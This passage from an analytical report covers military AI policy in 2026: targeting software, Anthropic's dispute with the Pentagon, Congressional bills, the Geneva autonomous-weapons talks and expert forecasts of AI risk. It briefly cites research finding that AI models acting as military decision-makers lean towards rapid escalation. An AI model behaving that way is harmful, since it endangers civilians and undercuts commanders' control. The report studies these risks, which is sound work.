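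The claim about personal data is the most original of the four and the hardest to support. It requires that companies collect information about civilians from websites and data brokers, that models retain some of it, that someone extracts it, and that an army uses it to watch or target people. Researchers have demonstrated the extraction of training data, but the last step is doubtful. Synthetic battlefield images don't depend on anyone's personal data, and Primer's product processes its sources when an analyst uses it, so it needn't rely on data retained by a model.

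An army trying to find a particular person would learn more from this week's phone records than from the incomplete information a model retains from old web pages. A general-purpose model probably helps more by quickly sifting records the army already holds. If so, removing personal data from training would protect people's privacy but do little to protect them from being targeted. Keeping commercial models out of targeting systems would affect targeting more directly, although the army could still use specialised software such as Lavender.

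Much of the paper is about danger to the United States. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that adversaries could use Americans' data against them, and that general-purpose models give attackers new ways into military systems. Securitization theory suggests that a government will listen to this kind of argument, because it presents the state's own technology as something an enemy could exploit. Civilians in other countries benefit only if measures meant to protect the United States also protect them.

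### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West followed the paper in 2025 with *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, published by the AI Now Institute. They ask how much risk a society should accept from military AI and who should decide. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis.

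Starr distinguished between the amount of risk people are willing to bear (risk tolerance) and the level above which somebody must act (a risk threshold). For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target 10,000 times stricter. He thought that in a democracy technologists should estimate the risk and leave the decision to others, and he saw letting experts decide as a sign of autocracy.

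Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has set a threshold of this kind for AI, and that companies and AI safety organisations have set their own standards instead. They believe established safety engineering would rule out many AI systems for military use. In their account, talk of an arms race with China and of existential risk gives people an excuse to lower the standard.

Starr's method fits war less well than it fits power stations. People who live near a reactor get electricity from it and can vote for the politicians who regulate it, while people under a targeting system usually can't vote in the country that operates it. A threshold set in Washington would therefore lack their consent, even after careful public debate. It might still help them, because a limit on the share of people that software may wrongly flag would give officers and investigators a specific standard to check,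 which the general duty to take precautions does not.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the standard because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. That is a good reason to set an absolute limit on errors, but finding out whether the software adds to civilian deaths requires comparing it with officers who work without it. An error rate of 10% would be an improvement in an army whose officers are wrong 20% of the time, but it could still be unacceptable.

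Their claim that "AI safety" proponents are working to speed up the adoption of AI in defence is too broad. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company, helped bring frontier models into classified work, but in early 2026 it refused to supply the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, has a head of military AI governance and spent November 2026 in Geneva pressing for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

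### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic had been a favoured supplier. Vincent (2026) recounts in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that its Claude was the first frontier model on the government's highly restricted classified networks. According to press reports summarised by the Congressional Research Service, the dispute began when Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might object to some uses and try to prevent them. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic and other developers to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes".

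Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. Because he did not reject the weapons on principle, the company's refusal to allow them could lapse as the models improve.

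On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security, to bar defence contractors from working with it, and to phase out its products within six months. Vincent notes that the supply-chain risk designation is normally used for foreign adversaries.

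On 9 March Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. The federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation while it heard the other case. Both cases continued, although the Congressional Research Service describes the appeals court's decision as undoing the injunction. Over the summer the San Francisco judge ruled for Anthropic again. Vincent reports that the judge considered the Pentagon's conduct troubling and retaliatory.

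The Washington court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to designate a company that had refused these uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. On 20 October, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties asked the full court to rehear the case. They pointed out that Congress had given this court sole authority over such designations, so no other court could revisit the ruling.

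All of this brought military AI more publicity than any research paper could have. Yet the two refusals barely address the targeting threat, because a ban on mass domestic surveillance protects people in the United States and a ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that suggests a person to target for an officer to approve. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so that disputed use was still hypothetical. The uses Anthropic was advertising included intelligence analysis and operational planning, which are much closer to what Khlaaf and colleagues had warned about.

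### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon holds that a government, not its suppliers, should decide how to use what it buys, within the law. This position has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a department's budget, but nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. If every supplier could attach its own conditions, commanders would have to track different forbidden uses for each piece of software.

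The appeals court also worried about reliability during an operation. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Each side therefore argued that the other's preferred model would be unsafe. Anthropic feared attacks on the wrong target, and the Pentagon feared a model that would stop working when soldiers needed it.

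Officials could add that the department's Directive 3000.09 already requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon. A weapon with a person "in the loop" attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon with a person "on the loop" attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A weapon with the person "out of the loop" selects and attacks targets without further intervention. The requirement applies to all three, and a commander can meet it by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then acts alone.

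Khlaaf and Myers West's reading of Starr partly supports the Pentagon. If technologists should estimate risks and leave the decision to democratic institutions, Amodei was within his role when he reported that the models were unreliable, and arguably outside it when he refused to supply them. But the democratic institutions Starr had in mind include legislatures and regulators, which have decided very little. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on how reliable those models must be. The directive is the department's own document, and the secretary can change it as long as he notifies the defence committees within 30 days. So for many uses, a company that promises to allow everything lawful lets the Pentagon set the limits.

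The government could also have protected its freedom to choose without punishing the supplier, by ending the contract and buying from somebody else, as it did in May when other developers agreed to put their models on classified networks. The 17 former officials argued that the designation was a pretext, because the Pentagon announced it on social media before taking any formal steps. They added that the department had never explained why it should have a capability for mass domestic surveillance or how it could use one lawfully. The judge in San Francisco was persuaded that the Pentagon had retaliated, but two of the three appeals judges were not, so the courts were still divided in late October.

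Even if the Pentagon is right about who should decide, it may not decide well. If it is right, the case for legislation is stronger, because a company's refusal is a poor substitute for a public rule and protects nobody once a rival agrees to do the work.

### What Congress did

Congress had taken some interest in autonomous weapons before the dispute, mostly by asking for information. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 introduced the duty to report changes to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the military has approved and deployed. These duties are binding, but they only require the Pentagon to tell Congress what it is doing, not to change it.

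After February, some legislators called for the two sides to settle and for Congress to set rules. In a few weeks around the start of June, Democrats introduced at least five bills on autonomous weapons or military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee included most of one bill, by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, in its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The committee finished the draft on 10 June, two days after Reed and Coons introduced the bill.

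The committee's text would turn the Pentagon's existing review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The military would keep records of the data and logic used to select targets, and a central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

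Records of how software selected a target would be the most useful of these measures for the targeting threat. After a strike on the wrong house, investigators could use them to find out whether the software had misread the data or an officer had ignored a warning. But the final law's definition of covered systems might exclude software that only makes recommendations, and records that stay inside the Pentagon would help outsiders only if somebody published findings from them.

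The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. It also chose a text whose protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those other Democrats had proposed. The framework combined more use of military AI with better supervision, so senators who mainly wanted one or the other could vote for it.

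The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own defence bill on 4 June. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) describes a series of politically charged debates before the approval, including one about the war with Iran. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and finds the House friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee. The Senate's framework was therefore still a proposal, and the two chambers would have to agree on a single text before any of it became law.

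Another proposal addresses military AI but not the danger to the people it might kill. In October Gillibrand and a Republican, Jim Banks, proposed a bill that would give companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Banks as saying that the bill would help to stop insider threats and preserve America's AI advantage. Reports on worrying behaviour might occasionally reveal a danger to civilians, but the bill's stated purpose is to protect the department's own systems, people and operations.

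Kingdon's theory of policy windows describes these events well. Specialists had the wording ready, because much of it came from a directive that the Pentagon had updated in 2023. A public quarrel drew attention to the problem, and an unpopular order from a Republican president gave Democrats a reason to act. Interest in pathogens did not have to fall for this to happen. California's law on catastrophic risk was in force throughout, and the companies kept their thresholds for biological weapons. That counts against the idea that attention to CBRN weapons had been keeping military AI off the agenda, at least in Congress.

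### Geneva, November 2026

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. In practice, its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty, and a review conference that November was the last good chance to meet it.

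Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reported that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then circulated a draft mandate with 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and Reuters gave a similar number.

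The conference began on 16 November and was due to finish on the evening of the 20th, but it ran until the next morning while delegates weakened the proposal line by line. The table follows Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and parts of his account describe closed meetings, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

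| Date | What states would do |
|---|---|
| 23 October (Schialer's draft) | Negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the convention, by 2028 |
| 19 November, evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol or an "instrument" |
| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| 21 November, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
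| 21 November, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The word "instrument" covers both binding and non-binding agreements, so states postponed the most important question. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Both comments appear in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nakamitsu has a point, since the talks could have collapsed and the new mandate has an end date. But the states that wanted a treaty gave up most of what they had asked for, and any one government can still veto the result in 2028.

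Russia was the most persistent objector. It had blocked the agenda on the first day, and on the last day it repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Løvold heard that the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would let it agree to any negotiations. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules.

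Washington says guidelines would be enough because the laws of war already govern how armies fight. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Russia, India and Turkey took the same view at the preparatory talks in September. Le Poidevin also found that the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and that Washington had formally approached at least six countries for support. The legal argument is respectable, although the ICRC starts from the same premise and still wants new binding rules. On the Friday afternoon, delegates offered a protocol to "specify" and "codify" existing law, which the American government could have accepted if it were worried only about repeating that law.

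Even if the treaty's supporters had won everything they wanted, the treaty would not have covered software that only recommends targets, because the expert group's draft definition leaves it out. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, complained after the conference about "AI in the targeting cycle", so campaigners may be trying to widen the subject. Governments that would not negotiate about the narrower subject are unlikely to welcome a wider one.

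### Why binding rules did not follow

A presidential order, two lawsuits, several bills and a UN vote in ten months amount to a steep rise in attention to military AI, though nobody has counted documents on the subject before and after 2026. So far this attention has produced few new limits on how armies choose targets, and the most forceful government measure in the American dispute restricted the company that had refused to remove its own limits.

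The consensus rule explains much of what happened in Geneva, where a few governments blocked about a hundred others. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere. States did this for landmines in 1997, but neither the United States nor Russia joined that treaty. An agreement outside the convention could make autonomous weapons less acceptable and bind the countries that signed it. But the countries that object most would stay out, so their veto is only part of the problem. The consensus rule also doesn't explain what happened in Congress, where a majority can pass a law if the president signs it, though defence bills usually take most of a year.

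Secrecy is a better explanation for the years before 2026. The Pentagon has not published everything it does with commercial models, and legislators find it hard to regulate a practice they learn about from leaks. The timing of the bills fits this explanation, since they came after reports of the Maduro operation and the quarrel with Anthropic had made some of those uses public. But secrecy can't explain what happened next, because members of the armed services committees can ask for classified briefings, and the diplomats in Geneva had plenty of information about drones in Ukraine and Sudan. Secrecy may also be a symptom, because governments hide practices they want to protect from interference.

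State interest best fits the pattern of objections. The governments that resisted binding rules include some of the largest producers of advanced weapons. The United States and Russia are rivals in most things, yet both worked to weaken the same text. Rivalry alone doesn't explain this, because each would have welcomed rules that constrained the other. They seem either to value their own freedom of action more than they fear the other's weapons, or to doubt that the other would comply.

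This explanation doesn't easily account for a vote by a Senate committee, controlled by the president's party, to put legal duties on its own country's forces. The vote shows that states can restrain themselves, but the details suggest that senators accepted restraint because it put little burden on the military. Much of the committee's text repeats a directive that the Pentagon already has, and senators combined it with encouragement to use more AI.

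Governments might also resist rules because the technology works. Defence officials say the United States needs AI to make decisions faster than opposing armies can. If better software also reduced mistakes, a strict rule could lead to more deaths among civilians as well as soldiers. Governments would then have a decent reason to object beyond self-interest. But faster decisions aren't necessarily better. Vincent cites research suggesting that AI models acting as military decision-makers are biased towards rapid escalation when time is short.

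Governments' belief that the software is militarily useful is enough to explain what they did in 2026, whether or not the belief is true. To justify that belief, they would need results from realistic tests, including how often the software flags the wrong person. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association notes that, in its budget request the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

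## Expert rankings of AI risks and the arithmetic of priority

A threat can get a lot of attention in speeches and laws without deserving it. Judging whether it does requires estimates of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much of it people could prevent. Researchers have collected such estimates from experts for AI-assisted epidemics, and the estimates give good reason to take that threat seriously. Hardly anyone has asked experts the same questions about targeting software.

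### The Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. In this study, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks, the same MIT categories that Hung and colleagues used to count federal documents. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

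For each risk, participants estimated the probability of five levels of harm in the five years to 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), with the probabilities adding up to 100%. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

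The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column gives the share of all participants who put the risk among their top three concerns.

| Risk | Severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | With mitigations | Top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
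| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | Below 21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | Below 21.6% |

The severity scores are almost identical and the intervals overlap, so the order within the table means little. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

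The vote on top concerns is closer to the choice an official faces, because each expert could pick only three risks. If they had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. About twice that share chose weapons and cyberattacks, but nearly three-quarters did not. Disinformation and influence at scale, a category that includes surveillance, came third with 22.1%.

Overreliance on AI, which would cover an officer who trusts targeting software too much, ranked eighth in the vote but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people voting outside their own field may choose risks that are prominent in public debate, or that voters may care about something the severity scale misses.

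### A million deaths or $100 billion

To rate risks as different as job losses and nerve gas on one scale, the study's designers described each level of severity for ten kinds of harm. They adapted the scale from earlier ones, including CSET's. The catastrophic level includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a "total surveillance state" and the worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but they raised it after a pilot test because cybercrime already costs more than that each year.

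Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms on the same level may not be equally bad, and the mismatch between deaths and financial losses is large. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a risk estimate discussed below, treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million a death. At that rate, a million deaths would be more than 80 times as bad as a loss of $100 billion.

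Some experts counted financial losses. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the scale would count it as a catastrophe. Much of the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks could therefore reflect cybercrime, so it is not a 21% chance that AI-assisted weapons will kill a million people. The published averages don't separate cybercrime from weapons attacks.

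News coverage makes it easy to miss that financial losses could count as a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) included the definition, but few people who remember the headline will remember that detail.

The wording also left experts unsure what to compare AI with. One asked whether to count all harm in which AI plays a part, or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. Only the second count matches the uplift that developers try to measure.

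### Who answered, and about what

The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. The other participants came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about it than people who don't. Of the participants who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America.

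Participants rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about. Eighty-four claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 80 in power centralisation and 34 in environmental harm. The severity ranking therefore compares ratings from different groups, and each group may worry most about its own subject.

The categories overlap too. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under either weapons or dangerous capabilities. The weapons category also combines pathogens with malware and autonomous weapons, so its high score can't show which of them worried people.

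Targeting software has no category of its own in the study, and at least one expert raised it under discrimination, mentioning biased "killchain decisions". Experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors are to AI risks, and they put national security, defined as the armed forces, among the most vulnerable. They were not asked how much harm armed forces might do to other people with AI, although the weapons category includes states' autonomous weapons.

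### Why forecasters give lower numbers

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and 80 experts took part in the largest tournament on existential risk, held in 2022. Saeri and colleagues put the tournament estimates at between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Much of the gap comes from definitions, since the 2022 tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people or more.

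A newer source allows a closer comparison. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts who make regular forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event did occur, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate:

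0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16% by 2031

The money threshold is the same as in the Delphi study, and the death threshold is 20,000 times lower. These thresholds should be much easier to reach, yet the panel's estimate is below the 21% that Delphi experts gave to weapons and cyberattacks alone. Part of the difference is probably because the panel had to imagine a single event, while Delphi experts could add up five years of losses.

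More of the gap may be explained by the Delphi figures being means and the panel's being medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. Delphi experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so a few very high answers could have pulled up the mean.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi team's public summary, argues that most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable". The frameworks it cites are American guidelines for dam safety. A dam with a 10% chance of killing a million people would be intolerable, but a 10% chance of $100 billion in fraud is a different problem. The Delphi study is good evidence that people who work on AI weapons and cyberattacks consider them very serious, but its percentages depend too much on the scale to use in a calculation.

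### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

Forecasts about biology use narrower questions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the year as 2028. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and the institute reports that 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

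The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which models have since done. With safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%, which implies that safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median answer was also 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The respondents then learned that a laboratory trial had found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. Among the 65 who answered again, the median fell to 0.2%.

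Most forecasters had expected the models to help novices more than they did, and virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result. Expertise in viruses evidently doesn't make someone good at estimating how much a chatbot helps. But models have improved since mid-2025, so the forecasters' median of 0.2% may already be too low. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median would rise to 0.7%.

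These figures cover accidents as well as attacks, because Parry and colleagues count a laboratory leak as human-caused. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* isolates attacks by a lone individual. It supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year implies an average epidemic of about 1.4 million deaths:

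12,000 ÷ (1.0% − 0.15%) ≈ 1.4 million

Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the estimate arrived at similar medians, all with high uncertainty.

### Forecasts of military AI

One result from the expert panel's 2026 forecasts supports critics of the emphasis on pathogens. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, people most often named errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Deliberate weaponisation of AI ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. But the low threshold favours frequent, smaller disasters, so the ranking may not hold for events that kill a million people.

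Older military forecasts were mostly about autonomous weapons. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* looks back at a Metaculus forecasting question on whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025. The question resolved as "no" in January 2025, although Founders Pledge calls the outcome close. It did not cover software that suggests human targets to an officer.

Military AI could also cause a catastrophe, which a count of deaths from mistaken strikes would leave out. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, warns that military AI could weaken deterrence by making states less confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. It could also introduce vulnerabilities into command and control.

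*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, most of whom had worked for the US government. Respondents ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond human command as the top military risk, and 54% thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. These answers describe concern rather than probability. One author also took part in the Delphi study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

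No published forecast seems to estimate how many additional civilian deaths targeting software will cause. The pathogen threat has several estimates, although they disagree.

### Probability, harm, share prevented and cost

Expected harm is only part of a case for priority, because effort has to change something. A simple formula for the value of effort is:

Value = (p × H × s) ÷ C

Here *p* is the yearly probability of the harm, *H* is its size, *s* is the share of it that the effort prevents, and *C* is the cost.

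Many charitable funders use a related formula with three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 at the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote a mathematical version in 2014. Multiplying the factors cancels the middle terms:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

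"Neglectedness" here measures the percentage by which an extra dollar increases a field's funding. An extra $1 million increases a $10 million field by 10% and a $1 billion field by 0.1%. *Against neglectedness* argues that the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which popularised the formula, gives this factor too much weight. A campaign for political reform, for example, may achieve nothing until it is large enough to win. So a small campaign on targeting software could be neglected and still be a poor use of the next dollar.

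A hypothetical example shows how the simpler formula works. Suppose that targeting software is certain to add 2,000 civilian deaths a year, and that an AI-assisted pandemic would kill 5 million people. For the same cost, one programme would cut the deaths from targeting by a tenth, and another would cut the chance of the pandemic by a tenth.

Deaths prevented by the targeting programme = 2,000 × 0.1 = 200 a year

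Deaths prevented by the pandemic programme = p × 5,000,000 × 0.1 = 500,000p a year

The two are equal when p = 200 ÷ 500,000 = 0.0004, or 0.04% a year. If the pandemic is more likely than that, the pandemic programme prevents more deaths on average. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the invented example | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04% |
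| The pandemic programme costs a fifth as much | 0.008% |
| Military AI also has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of starting a war that kills 500 million, which the targeting programme cuts by a tenth | 0.14% |
| Targeting software adds 10,000 deaths a year | 0.2% |
| The pandemic programme cuts the risk by only a hundredth | 0.4% |
| The pandemic kills 100,000 people | 2% |

The break-even point moves 250-fold, although none of the changes is outlandish. A small chance of a very large war adds 5,000 expected deaths a year, more than the 2,000 certain deaths. But a programme that only corrected mistakes in target lists would do little about such a war, so the war scenario assumes a broader programme.

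Real forecasts don't settle the comparison either. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the 2025 study means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, if each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people. The estimate for lone attackers is ten times higher. After the laboratory trial, forecasters put the risk from all human causes at 0.2%, which means at least 200 expected deaths a year, and AI would account for only some of those.

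The estimate of 2,000 added deaths from targeting is even less certain, and the true number is negative if the software saves more civilians than it kills.

Estimates of the share prevented also cover some threats better than others. Forecasters have estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk of epidemics, and the Delphi study's figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12% with mitigations. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague and didn't ask about cost. For targeting software, both the share prevented and the cost are unknown.

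### Harms that resist counting

A man who learns that an army's software reads his messages may stop going to meetings or calling his relatives. A count of deaths misses this harm if no strike ever hits him. The Delphi scale is meant to account for such harm by placing a total surveillance state on the same level as a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues admit that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million, and an uncertainty that large can decide the whole ranking.

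Defenders of the method can answer that leaving liberty out gives it a value of zero, which is worse than a rough guess. The loss of liberty can also be forecast. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two more of the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Some of the experts with higher forecasts said that AI would strengthen surveillance and repression.

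That forecast estimates how likely the loss is, but not how bad it would be. The sensible course is to report losses of liberty separately from deaths and let legislators weigh them openly, because any single total relies on a conversion rate that obscures how the two were weighed.

### Responsibility for one's own state

The formula treats all deaths alike, whoever causes them. Many people think a government has a stronger duty not to kill civilians than to stop a stranger from killing them. On this view, citizens who pay for an army's targeting software share some responsibility for its mistakes, and can't excuse them by pointing to a larger danger elsewhere.

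One reply is that a death is equally bad whether or not the state causes it. Governments also have a special duty to protect their own people, which would favour work on pathogens. A compromise is to keep the calculation but give extra weight to harms that the state itself causes. If each such death counted five times, the break-even probability in the example would rise from 0.04% to 0.2%, which might change the ranking.

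Responsibility can also matter for a practical reason, which is that a government has more control over its own staff. It can order its officers to spend longer checking a name, but it has no such control over an unknown person with a pathogen. If this control makes the targeting programme more effective or cheaper, the formula already accounts for that.

Some people refuse to weigh risks at all for certain acts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that the urgent question may be which actions to put off-limits "regardless of the odds". In their survey, 96% said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 56% supported a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation, and 52% supported a ban on AI in mass surveillance. The prohibitions in their main findings don't cover software that proposes a target for an officer to approve.

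A government could combine prohibitions with arithmetic by banning some uses outright and comparing the remaining programmes by the harm they prevent. It would still need to compare harms when dividing inspectors between two bans. A rule against causing any civilian deaths would be stricter than the laws of war.

### Very small probabilities

An event with a yearly probability of 0.04% happens about once in 2,500 years, so nobody has a long enough record to check the figure against. A sceptic could add that anyone can make a risk rank higher by imagining a bigger disaster. If the invented pandemic killed 5 billion people, the break-even probability would fall to 0.00004%, and almost any imagined end of civilisation would rank above 2,000 certain deaths.

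This objection is serious for arguments that depend on such small probabilities, but most published forecasts for epidemics are higher. A risk of 1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks. Regulators also act on rare dangers, as Starr's limits for nuclear power show.

Uncertainty doesn't automatically favour the sceptic either. Someone who finds 0.005% and 1% equally believable should use their average, about 0.5%, which is more than ten times the break-even figure. But averaging gives the most alarmed forecaster the most influence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop, reports that few experts know both AI and the danger in question, that groups of experts disagree, and that the problem of checking estimates against real outcomes remains unsolved.

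A high guess deserves more weight when people have tested some of the steps it depends on. The forecasters who learned the results of the laboratory trial seem to have reasoned this way. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. Their answers ended up much closer together.

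## Trials, capability tests and records of harm

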